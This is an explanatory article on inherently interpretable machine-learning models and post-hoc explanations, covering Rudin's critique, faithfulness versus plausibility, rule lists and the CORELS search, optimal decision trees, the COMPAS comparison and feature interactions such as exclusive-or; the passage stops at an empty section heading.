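# Inherently interpretable models: rules, attention and their limitations

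## Interpretable models and after-the-fact explanations

An inherently interpretable model is a machine-learning model restricted in form so that a person can see how it reaches a prediction. The main alternative is to leave the model unrestricted and use a separate method to explain its predictions afterwards. Research on making learned models comprehensible goes back at least to the early 1990s. The choice matters most when a prediction is used to decide something about a person, such as a loan, a diagnosis or release from jail.

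A bank that makes loans has records of past borrowers. Each record lists *features* (input variables) such as income, total debt and number of late payments, along with whether the borrower repaid. A *model* is a calculation that turns a new applicant's features into a prediction, here "will repay" or "will default". In *training*, a computer adjusts that calculation until its predictions fit the past records. No one writes the finished calculation by hand, and it can easily be too complex for anyone at the bank to follow.

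Such a model is a *black box*. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) applies the term to a model whose calculation is too complicated for any human to comprehend or whose owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple units, are black boxes because of their complexity. The largest at the time had hundreds of billions of connections, according to Fleisher (2022) in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. COMPAS, a score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, is a black box because it is secret. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it well enough if its owner published it. Outsiders at least know which features go into a complicated but open model, but they may not even be able to run a secret one on a test case. Fleisher adds that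 a model can be opaque simply because the reader lacks technical training, as most loan applicants presumably do.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's prediction, produced by a separate method after training. Fleisher's main example is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Suppose the bank's network refuses an applicant. LIME makes many copies of the application with different salaries, debt totals and other details, and runs the network on each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the features to the network's outputs, counting the copies closest to the real application most heavily. The features with the largest weights form the explanation, which might be that debt counted strongly against the applicant and salary hardly mattered. For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels whose change would most alter the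 output. A counterfactual explanation names a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as $1,000 less debt. Much of the appeal of these methods is that they don't change the model, so the bank gives up no accuracy by using them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) discusses them alongside interpretable models and mechanistic interpretability, a newer line of work that aims to identify what the internal parts of a trained network do.

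### Three senses of "interpretable"

Rudin declines to give an all-purpose definition of interpretability. She says designers usually constrain the form of an interpretable model so that it is useful to someone or fits expert knowledge of the subject, for instance by forcing predicted risk to rise with the number of missed payments. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list "ante-hoc", "explainable-by-design" and "self-interpretable" as other names for the same idea.

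In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected to the loose use of "interpretability" and distinguished three things people mean when they call a model transparent. *Simulatability* means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which is a weighted sum of features, one can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, but Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its methods under these headings, though usage has drifted. For example, *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies "algorithmic transparency" to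 the procedure that generates the output, not to training.

A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, mathematicians completely understand how a linear model with ten thousand features trains, but nobody could compute its output by hand. Decomposability is also easy to overrate. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or weakened immunity. A reader who understands what the vaccination feature represents would still be wrong to take its weight as the effect of vaccination.

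Lipton's distinctions also show why a whole family of models shouldn't be called interpretable. Suppose the bank trains a model that consists of five if-then rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. One rule refuses applicants with at least four bad past debts; another refuses those with a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts. A clerk who needs ten seconds per rule can check an applicant in under a minute. If the model instead had 5,000 such rules, each would still be in plain English, so the model would be as decomposable as before, but it would take the clerk nearly fourteen hours to check an applicant who matches none of them. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* makes the same point about large numbers of simple rules. Lipton goes further and suggests that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a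 compact neural network. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its decision trees before treating them as simulatable.

Even a 5,000-rule model can make some individual predictions easy to explain. Lipton notes that the size of a model and the work behind a single prediction can grow at very different rates. A decision tree that asks twelve yes-or-no questions along every path can have 4,096 endpoints, yet each prediction takes only twelve answers. Rudin observes that a bank using a rule model for credit can show a refused applicant the one rule that applied, even if the model has hundreds of rules, and that rule is a sufficient and true reason for the refusal. Confirming an approval takes more work, because someone must check that none of the rules applies. The refused applicant also learns nothing about the other 4,999 rules, so the explanation doesn't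 help a regulator who wants to know how the bank treats people in general.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that earlier work often treated as one. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people.

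An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which one component makes the prediction and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates a text to go with it. The text sounds like something a person would say because the training rewarded that, but nothing ties it to the prediction. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. Lipton recounts a model of pneumonia deaths, by Caruana and colleagues, that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. A doctor would find this absurd, but a faithful explanation of the model has to include it. The pattern in the records was real, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatics would have lost the treatment that kept them alive. A more plausible explanation that left out asthma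 would have hidden this danger.

Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst explanation is one that is convincing but false. For example, a judge might read one next to a prediction of reoffending and take it for the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that people cannot rate an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) therefore treats deliberately pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem.

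### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, is the best-known attack on post-hoc explanation. Its central argument is short. Suppose an explanation matched everything that the black box computes. The explanation would then be a readable model with the same predictions, and the bank could throw the black box away. So any explanation that someone keeps alongside a black box must depart from it somewhere. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the remaining tenth, and if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, one cannot trust the explanations and therefore cannot trust the black box either. For high-stakes decisions, people should use an interpretable model instead. (This last step also needs such a model to exist at similar accuracy, which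 Rudin believes is often the case.)

The opening argument depends on what one means by an explanation. Rudin defines it as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the black box's behaviour, and for explanations of that kind the argument is nearly conclusive. But an account can be true without being complete. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that they would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The bank can verify this exactly by running the black box on the changed application, yet the statement could not replace the model. Rudin implicitly accepts this when she criticises counterfactual explanations. She questions their usefulness, on the grounds that several changes may each be enough to reverse a refusal, that the easiest one differs from person to person, and that the bank does not know which it is. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues similarly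 that an account of one decision can complement an understanding of the whole model without competing with it.

The figure of 90% agreement between the explanation model and the black box is, if anything, generous. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) cites tests in which the best feature-importance method only approached 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower. The cases where the two models disagree are less dangerous, however, because the bank can detect them. When it explains a particular refusal, it already has the black box's output for that applicant and can compute the explanation model's output as well. If the two differ, the bank knows that the explanation has failed and can withhold it. The harder problem is the other 90% of cases, where the outputs agree but the bank has no sign of whether the reasons do too.

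Rudin also discusses this problem, and her argument is stronger than the arithmetic. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. In the data she has worked with, however, both features correlate with race. A second model could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that a person will be arrested because they are black, but that rule would misstate how the first model computes them. She believes something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS appears not to be linear, and it may not use race at all beyond its correlation with the other features. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the general point that, because features often correlate, an explanation model can use different ones from the black box. Researchers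 often test an explanation model by its *fidelity*, the rate at which it reproduces the black box's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this practice to an assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and the recidivism example contradicts that assumption.

The step from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box is weaker. As Lipton observes, if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted and interpretability adds nothing. On this view, a bank could test its network on thousands of past loans and rely on the result without any explanation. The pneumonia model shows the limit of this argument. Its prediction about asthmatics was correct on the records but would have become false once doctors acted on it, and nobody could have detected this from a score on past records.

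Rudin's best-known illustration shows how an explanation can contain too little information to be useful. She presents a photograph of a Siberian husky with two saliency maps, one highlighting the network's evidence for a husky and the other its evidence for a transverse flute. The highlighted regions look essentially the same, because saliency maps tend to pick out edges, and these are in the same place whichever label is being explained. The maps show which part of the image the network uses, but not what it does with that part. Rudin adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which makes both the map and the network seem better than they are.

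One example cannot establish how often this happens, and a map of the regions a network relies on is sometimes all a developer needs. Fleisher retells a case from the LIME paper in which a classifier reliably separated wolves from huskies. The highlighted regions were patches of snow. The wolves in the training pictures happened to stand in snow, and the classifier had learned the background. The map could expose this fault since the classifier was relying on the wrong part of the image. The husky and flute maps fail because they do not show how the network used the highlighted pixels, which was the open question.

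### Replies from philosophy and medicine

Fleisher offers the fullest philosophical answer. He grants that an explanation model computes a different function from the black box and matches it imperfectly, but he denies that it therefore gives little understanding. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. Although they do, students who learn the law still come to understand why gases behave as they do. Scientists call such a useful, deliberate falsehood an idealization. In Fleisher's view, LIME also idealizes when it sets the influence of minor features to zero, which simplifies the explanation and shows which features made no important difference.

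Sullivan accepts the principle but doubts its application. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM, which, to make computation easier, capped the spread of nitrogen from roads at five kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. That simplification shifted blame onto farms, and the institute later removed it. On the view Sullivan adopts, a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Physicists can check this for the gas law by adding the missing interactions term by term and seeing that the corrections shrink towards zero at low pressure. A bank that runs LIME on a neural network usually has no comparable check. Sullivan's own analysis finds that the leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods often fail as idealizations, though she thinks researchers could repair them. The dispute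 seems best framed as one about whether an explanation's false parts are harmless, since falsehood alone does not make an explanation bad. Someone has to show that they are harmless, and no one has done this for most black boxes.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) bases its case on the practical usefulness of these explanations. It cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists with saliency maps identified lung lesions on chest x-rays 4.7 percentage points more accurately than radiologists who saw only the black box's output. Those with maps were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also concede considerable contrary evidence, including one study in which explanations sometimes increased people's uncritical reliance on the machine and another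 in which teams did worse with explanations than without.

Even a clear benefit to users would not show that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights reflect nothing in the model's reasoning. Hatherley and colleagues answer that patients already rely on doctors whose stated reasons may not reflect how they reached their judgments. That is true, but Lipton points to college admissions, where stated reasons such as "leadership" have often disguised discrimination.

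The radiologist and the hospital want the same thing, but a bank and an applicant it has refused may not. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that many different local explanations fit the same decision, so the party that supplies the explanation can pick the one that suits it, and no one can detect the choice. In such settings, Rudin's conclusion holds even if every explanation the bank could choose is true as far as it goes.

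### The families and the charges against them

Interpretable models are meant to avoid these problems because the explanation is the calculation itself. A model with five rules easily achieves this, but other models need to be checked. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it by the same standards as a post-hoc method. Ji and colleagues similarly warn that neural networks with built-in explanations may, without further constraints, display quantities that reflect accidental correlations or tangled combinations of features.

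Researchers describe several families of model as inherently interpretable. Rule-based models use if-then conditions to make decisions. Additive models add up separate functions to get a score, each using one feature or a few, so a person can plot and read each function separately. Attention-based networks compute weighted averages over the positions of an input, such as the words of a sentence. Many researchers have interpreted the weights as a record of which positions mattered, but others dispute this. Concept bottleneck models are neural networks that first predict a set of concepts named by people, then use those concepts to make the final prediction.

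Critics say these models miss or hide complex interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. They also object that experts may have to write the rules, choose the features or name the concepts by hand, and then keep them up to date. The most damaging criticism is a lack of faithfulness, meaning that the rule, curve or set of weights a model displays is not always the reason for its prediction.

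## Rule-based models and how they are learned

Rule-based models are arguably the most readable, since every prediction comes with an if-then statement. According to *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025), researchers have worked on learning them from data since the 1970s. A *rule* pairs a condition with a prediction, such as "if the applicant has three or more late payments, refuse". The condition may join several tests with "and". Rules can be combined in different ways, and the same small loan model can take three forms.

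A *rule list* is an ordered set of rules in which the first rule that applies to a case determines the prediction. The last line is a default for cases that no rule matches.

1. If the applicant has three or more late payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if income is above $50,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if debt is above $20,000, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

A *rule set* has no order, and any number of its rules may apply to the same applicant.

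- If the applicant has three or more late payments, refuse.
- If income is $50,000 or less and debt is above $20,000, refuse.
- If neither rule applies, approve.

A *decision tree* asks one question at a time. Each answer leads to another question or to a final prediction, known as a leaf.

- Three or more late payments? If yes, refuse. If no:
  - Income above $50,000? If yes, approve. If no:
    - Debt above $20,000? If yes, refuse. If no, approve.

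All three forms produce the same refusals. Each path from the tree's first question to a leaf is a rule, so anyone can rewrite a tree as a rule set in which exactly one rule applies to each applicant. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes a rule list as a comb-shaped tree, because one answer to each question gives the decision and the other leads to the next question.

### Greedy and optimal learning

A learning program must pick a few good rules from an enormous number of candidates. The best-known programs do this *greedily*. CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993) build a tree by choosing the single question that best separates the training cases, dividing the cases by their answers, and repeating the process within each group. They never check whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. RIPPER (1995) also builds rules greedily, then prunes them and makes local improvements.

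Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, describe the greedy approach to trees as fast but provably suboptimal. Suppose borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither condition alone separates good borrowers from bad ones, so a greedy learner can miss them both, although the two together would classify everyone correctly.

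Rudin complains that greedy methods may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. She also points out that a poor greedy model is hard to diagnose, because the fault could lie with the search or with the decision to use rules at all. An *optimal* learner removes this doubt by finding the best model of a given form and proving that no other is better. "Best" needs an exact meaning here, and Rudin defines it as the model with the lowest value of

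share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model.

The size is the number of rules in a list or leaves in a tree. The designer chooses λ (lambda), the small penalty added to the score for each rule or leaf. With 100 past loans and λ = 0.01, a list of two rules that misclassifies 20 loans scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. If a third rule corrects one of those errors, the score is 0.19 + 0.03, which is still 0.22. If it corrects two, the score falls to 0.21. Another rule is therefore worth adding only if it corrects more than one of the 100 loans.

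The penalty also limits how long the best list can be. A list with no rules, which always predicts the more common outcome, is wrong at most half the time and so scores at most 0.5. With λ = 0.01, a list of more than 50 rules would score above 0.5 even if it made no errors.

### How CORELS searches rule lists

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, a program that finds the rule list with the lowest score. It works with yes-or-no features, so users must first divide quantities such as age into bands. A preliminary step collects candidate conditions, each made of one or two tests. CORELS then searches the lists that can be built from these candidates, in any order, using *branch and bound*. It extends partial lists one rule at a time (branching) and discards any that provably cannot lead to the best list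 (bounding).

Suppose 40 of the 100 past borrowers defaulted, and λ is again 0.01. The search would go as follows.

1. CORELS starts with the empty list, which approves everyone. It makes 40 errors and scores 0.40, the best score so far.
2. It tries the condition "three or more late payments" as the first rule. Suppose 30 borrowers meet the condition and 26 of them defaulted. The majority outcome sets the prediction, so the rule is "refuse", with four errors. Among the other 70 borrowers there are 14 defaulters, whom the default line wrongly approves. The list scores 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19 and becomes the new best.
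3. It tries "income of $50,000 or less" as the first rule instead. Suppose 50 borrowers meet this condition and 28 of them defaulted. The prediction is "refuse" again, with 22 errors. These errors are permanent, because the first rule that applies decides the case and no later rule can reach those 50 borrowers. Every list that begins with this rule must therefore score at least 0.22 + 0.01 = 0.23.
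4. Since 0.23 is worse than 0.19, CORELS discards this beginning along with all its continuations. With 100 candidate conditions, that single comparison removes more than 90 million lists of five rules.
5. CORELS keeps the late-payments rule as a beginning, because its own permanent errors give a lower limit of only 0.05. It adds this beginning to a queue, extends it with each remaining condition, and repeats the process until the queue is empty. The best list at that point is certain to be optimal.

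The order in which CORELS takes partial lists from the queue affects its speed but not the final score (*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, 2023).

Several other bounds speed up the search. Each rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a share λ of all training cases, since otherwise deleting it would improve the score. If two borrowers have identical features but only one defaulted, every list gets one of them wrong, and CORELS can add that unavoidable error to its lower limit.

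CORELS also avoids counting the same cases twice. It stores the lower bound for each partial list. When it extends a list with a new rule, it computes the new bound by adding λ and the rule's errors on the cases that earlier rules did not cover to the stored bound.

Symmetry reduces the search the most. Two partial lists with the same conditions in a different order leave the same cases for later rules, so CORELS needs to keep only the more accurate order. Angelino and colleagues calculate that for 100 candidate conditions and lists of up to five rules, this cuts the maximum number of partial lists from about 9.1 billion to 390 million. For 1,000 conditions and ten rules, the maximum falls by a factor of about 360,000. They report that without this step they could not solve most problems of reasonable size.

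### From lists to trees

Trees are harder to search than lists because there are far more possible trees of a given depth. GOSDT (Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) is one of several programs that combine branch and bound with *dynamic programming*, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer. Suppose a question divides the 100 loans into groups of 60 and 40. The best way to continue with the 60 doesn't depend on what happens to the 40, so the program can solve the two groups separately. The same group of loans also appears in many trees. For example, asking about late payments and then income leads to the same four groups as asking about income first. When a group reappears, the program looks up the stored answer instead of searching again. It also discards a question when the lower limits for its two groups add up to more than the best score found so far.

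According to Babbar and colleagues, optimal methods produce considerably smaller and more accurate trees than greedy learning, but scale badly. Their method, SPLIT, searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and chooses questions greedily near the leaves. This avoids most of the computation, because each extra level of depth multiplies the number of possible trees. They report that SPLIT runs orders of magnitude faster than earlier optimal methods with negligible loss in performance, though it does not guarantee that no better tree exists.

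Other recent work addresses the size of the input. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) deals with features such as income, where every distinct value is a possible cut-off. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) reduces the number of features and training cases that the search must process.

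None of these techniques removes the underlying difficulty. Siala and colleagues cite a 1976 proof by Hyafil and Rivest that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. For CORELS, *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) gives a worst-case running time proportional to the number of partial lists times the number of training cases. Adding cases therefore increases this bound only proportionally, but adding candidate conditions or allowing longer lists can make the search impractical.

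The running times reported by Angelino and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained CORELS on about 50,000 records of police stops in New York, with 46 candidate conditions, to predict whether officers would find a weapon. With λ = 0.04 the search took 0.6 seconds and gave a list of two rules. With λ = 0.01 it took 70 seconds and gave three rules, and with λ = 0.0025 it took about 27 minutes and gave between six and ten. At the middle setting, CORELS found the best list within a hundredth of a second and spent the rest of the 70 seconds proving that no other list was better. They also ran CORELS on a police data set of more than 500,000 training records, but with only 28 candidate conditions. They aim to handle up to about 1,000 conditions and ten rules, which they treat as a rough upper limit for a readable list. *Fairwashing* notes that on data with many features, CORELS can stop at a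 preset limit, in which case its list may not be optimal.

The proof of optimality is also limited to the training data, the chosen λ and the supplied candidate conditions. Rudin herself mentions one company's optimal trees that reportedly did no better than CART in many comparisons. The main benefits of optimal learning are shorter models and the knowledge that a disappointing result isn't due to the search.

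### Three rules and the COMPAS score

The best-known product of CORELS predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will face a new charge within two years:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
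- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Angelino and colleagues used records that ProPublica had collected on people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. Removing incomplete records left 6,907 people, 46% of whom faced a new charge. They split the records into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Lists of this kind, with slightly different age bands, were right in 66.5% of test cases on average. COMPAS was right in 66.0%, counting its medium and high scores as predictions of a new charge. Results varied by almost two percentage points between parts, so the half-point difference is not meaningful. Eight other learning methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, also showed no significant difference in accuracy.

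An even simpler list, with only age and prior offences, did about as well. None of the lists used race, even when it was among the candidate features given to CORELS. The lists still wrongly predicted new charges for black defendants more often than for white defendants, as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because black defendants in the data were younger and had more prior offences on average (4.4 against 2.6).

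The comparison favours the rule list in one way, because CORELS learned from Broward defendants, whereas experts designed COMPAS for general use. The comparison also reduces a ten-point score to a yes or no, so it doesn't test how well COMPAS ranks people by risk. Even so, it is good evidence that COMPAS's secrecy did not make it more accurate on this task. It is much weaker evidence that three rules are good enough for a bail decision, because both methods misclassify about one person in three, and predicting "no new charge" for everyone would be right 54% of the time.

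Critics have also attacked COMPAS for its complexity, which its vendor disputes. In January 2018, Dressel and Farid reported in *Science Advances* that a simple formula with two features was about as accurate as COMPAS, which they described as using 137 inputs. The vendor, equivant (formerly Northpointe), says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 are "needs factors" that play no part in the prediction. It also suspects that Dressel and Farid developed and tested their formula on the same sample, and it takes the similar accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, the researchers answered that their result stands however many features COMPAS uses.

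They are right about accuracy, but the number of inputs matters to another of Rudin's arguments. She supposes that people mistype 1% of the answers they enter. If COMPAS needs 130 answers, about 73% of assessments contain at least one error, compared with about 6% if it needs six. The company's response doesn't list the six inputs, and some of them could combine several answers, so the true share may lie in between. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* still puts the number of variables at up to 137, based on the company's 2009 documentation. Outsiders can't determine how many inputs COMPAS uses without seeing its formula, whereas anyone can count those in the rule list.

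### What a single rule tells the reader

A rule in a rule list applies only when no earlier rule does, so people can misread the list if they take each rule by itself, as they tend to do. For example, the second rule in the loan list approves anyone with an income above $50,000, but it applies only to people with fewer than three late payments. To explain a decision fully, the bank must also say that no earlier rule applied.

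The Broward list happens to avoid this problem because all three of its rules predict a new charge. Their order makes no difference, and "more than three prior offences" is always a sufficient reason for the prediction. Order does matter in one of the lists for New York police stops. It predicts a weapon if officers stopped the person over a suspicious object or if the stop took place on transit authority property. For the remaining stops, it predicts no weapon on housing authority property, then a weapon anywhere else in Manhattan, and no weapon in all other cases. Someone who read only the rule about Manhattan would be wrong about the list's prediction for many stops on housing authority property there.

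Finding the *shortest* sufficient reason is harder than following the list. Consider a woman of 30 in Broward County with one prior offence, for whom the list predicts no new charge. Her number of offences, together with either her age or her sex, is enough to guarantee that prediction regardless of the third feature. A reader can work this out for three rules, but Siala and colleagues cite a proof that the general problem is NP-hard for rule lists, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. They left lists out of their experiments for this reason. The difficulty is a serious objection to long lists but matters little for a list of three rules, and a person can still follow even a long list from top to bottom.

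Rule sets avoid the problem of order but allow contradictions. Suppose the bank kept "refuse anyone with three or more late payments" and "approve anyone with an income above $50,000" as unordered rules. An applicant with four late payments and an income of $60,000 would match both. The model needs a way to break the tie, such as a vote among the rules, and neither rule on its own explains the result. Siala and colleagues call this *negative overlap* and consider it the most worrying defect of rule sets.

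Siala and colleagues measured how often rules with different predictions overlap in the output of two standard toolkits. For each pair of such rules, a logic solver checked whether any possible case could satisfy both conditions, excluding impossible combinations such as a length that is both 17 and more than 30. About 50% of these pairs overlapped in rule sets from Orange, which had 175 rules on average, and 99% did in those from Boomer. The Boomer figure is unsurprising, as they acknowledge, because that program deliberately adds up the votes of many overlapping rules to gain accuracy.

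The Orange figure is more troubling, but it counts possible conflicts rather than conflicts found among real cases. Short rules about different features nearly always overlap in this sense, because one person can meet both conditions. This creates a trade-off, since short rules are also the easiest to read. The same study tested Anchors, a post-hoc method that explains predictions with rules, and between 0.25% and 9.4% of the opposing pairs overlapped. But the longest Anchors rules in each test had between 12 and 17 conditions, and rules that specific are less likely to overlap.

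Trees can't contradict themselves, because each case follows a single path, but their paths can contain *redundant* conditions. Some conditions follow from others on the same path, as "more than two late payments" follows from "more than five". Others are unnecessary because of the rest of the tree. In the loan tree, the last path approves applicants who have fewer than three late payments, an income of $50,000 or less, and debt of $20,000 or less. The income condition is irrelevant, because the tree also approves applicants with higher incomes who meet the other two conditions. An applicant who read the path might conclude that a low income had helped.

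Siala and colleagues looked for both kinds of redundancy in trees from scikit-learn, a widely used toolkit that learns trees greedily, and from Interpretable AI, a commercial product that they describe as learning optimal trees. Classification trees predict a category, and regression trees predict a number. The percentages in the table are the average share of conditions that are redundant in the affected trees.

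| Toolkit and task | Trees learned | Trees with conditions that repeat their own path | Trees with conditions unnecessary because of other paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classification | 196 | 123 (7%) | 175 (33%) |
| Interpretable AI, classification | 177 | 82 (3%) | 135 (10%) |
| scikit-learn, regression | 28 | 20 (18%) | 0 |
| Interpretable AI, regression | 28 | 25 (15%) | 2 (under 1%) |

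All 175 scikit-learn classification trees that the analysis completed had conditions of the second kind; it ran out of time on the other 21. Regression trees rarely have them because two leaves seldom predict exactly the same number. Siala and colleagues take the lower figures for Interpretable AI as a sign that optimal trees tend to be less redundant. That may be true, but they also let scikit-learn grow deeper trees, and its classification trees had about twice as many leaves.

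Redundancy is less serious than overlap, because a path with an unnecessary condition still gives a true and sufficient reason for the prediction. The reason is longer than it needs to be, but a program can find and delete the extra conditions. For rules that test whether features have particular values, Siala and colleagues prove that when a rule set has neither overlap nor redundancy, the rule that applies is itself a minimal explanation. A person can then read the explanation directly from the rule.

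### Small changes in the data

A learned rule can also depend on which cases happened to be in the training data. The ten rounds of the Broward test give only a limited measure of this, because any two training sets shared eight of their nine parts. In seven rounds CORELS found essentially the same three rules. In the other three it added a fourth, which predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. For a 24-year-old man with two prior offences, these three lists would predict a new charge and the other seven would not. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences as features, CORELS found the same list every time. With a smaller λ the lists grew longer and varied more.

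Greedy trees face an extra risk of instability, because a change in the first question alters the groups that all later questions divide. Optimal learning can still be unstable, because many models often have nearly the same score and a few different cases are enough to change which one comes first. The *Rashomon set* is the collection of all models of a given form that predict almost as well as the best one. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* extends CORELS to find this set for rule lists, and Babbar and colleagues do the same for near-optimal trees. With the whole set, a court could check whether all the good models agree about a defendant before relying on one model's rule.

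## Feature interactions in rules and additive models

Whether interpretable models miss or hide interactions depends partly on what counts as an interaction. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give an exact definition. Two features x₁ and x₂ do *not* interact in a function F if F splits into two parts that each leave one of them out:

F(x) = (a part without x₁) + (a part without x₂).

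If no such split exists, the features interact. Either part may contain any of the other features.

Four numbers are enough to show whether two yes-or-no features interact. Suppose the default rate is 10% for borrowers with neither late payments nor high debt, 25% for those with just one of the two, and 50% for those with both. Late payments then add 15 percentage points to the risk when debt is low and 25 points when it is high, so the features interact.

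On the *log-odds* scale, the two conditions don't interact. The *odds* of default are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, which gives 1/9, 1/3 and 1 for the three groups. Each condition triples the odds whether or not the other holds. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the log-odds are a sum of two parts, one for each condition, as the definition requires. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore defines the absence of interaction separately for differences in risk, log risk and log-odds. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 cases in which the logarithm of the outcome is a sum of two features plus noise. A regression on the raw outcome has a significant interaction term, but a regression on the logarithm does not.

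The choice of scale affects how people should read a model. Logistic regression, like most additive models for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up contributions to the log-odds. So even if such a model has no interaction terms, a bank can't conclude that late payments add the same number of percentage points to everyone's risk.

*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction *removable* if some change of scale makes it disappear. But the new scale may be meaningless. Taking the cube root of an outcome might remove an interaction, but it would be a poor basis for interpretation unless the outcome was something like a volume. The interactions that survive every change of scale are those in which an effect reverses direction, as when a treatment helps men on average and harms women.

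The *order* of an interaction is the number of features it involves. Three features have an interaction of order three if F cannot be written as a sum of three functions that each leave out one of them. For example, late payments might raise the effect of debt among the self-employed but not among people with a salary.

### Exclusive-or

The simplest reversal is *exclusive-or* (XOR), in which an outcome occurs when exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose a bank lends in dollars and euros while the exchange rate swings sharply in both directions, and the borrowers who default are those whose income and loan are in different currencies. Borrowers with a euro loan then default if their income is in dollars but not if it is in euros. Assume also that all four combinations of income and loan currency are equally common.

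| Income in euros? | Loan in euros? | Defaults? | Best additive fit | Prediction if one point or more means default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 50% | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 50% | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 50% | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% | Yes (wrong) |

Half the borrowers with a euro income default, and so do half of those with a dollar income. The default rate is also 50% for loans in either currency. In a model that adds a separate effect for each feature, both effects are therefore zero. With either least squares or logistic regression, the best fit is a constant that assigns every borrower a 50% risk.

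An additive score can still do better than a coin toss if the bank only needs a yes or no. The score in the last column of the table gives one point for a euro income and one for a euro loan, and predicts default for anyone with at least one point, which is right in three of the four cases. Ordinary fitting doesn't produce this score because it minimises the error of the predicted risks, not the number of wrong decisions.

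No additive score can get all four cases right. The scores of the two mixed combinations (one "yes" and one "no") have the same total as the scores of the two matching ones, because each total includes every feature's "yes" and "no" contributions once. The two mixed scores therefore can't both be above a threshold while the two matching scores are both below it.

Rules do not have this difficulty. Two rules cover the whole pattern: "If the income is in euros and the loan is not, predict default" and "If the loan is in euros and the income is not, predict default." A decision tree needs only four leaves to represent it.

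### Why greedy learners miss the pattern

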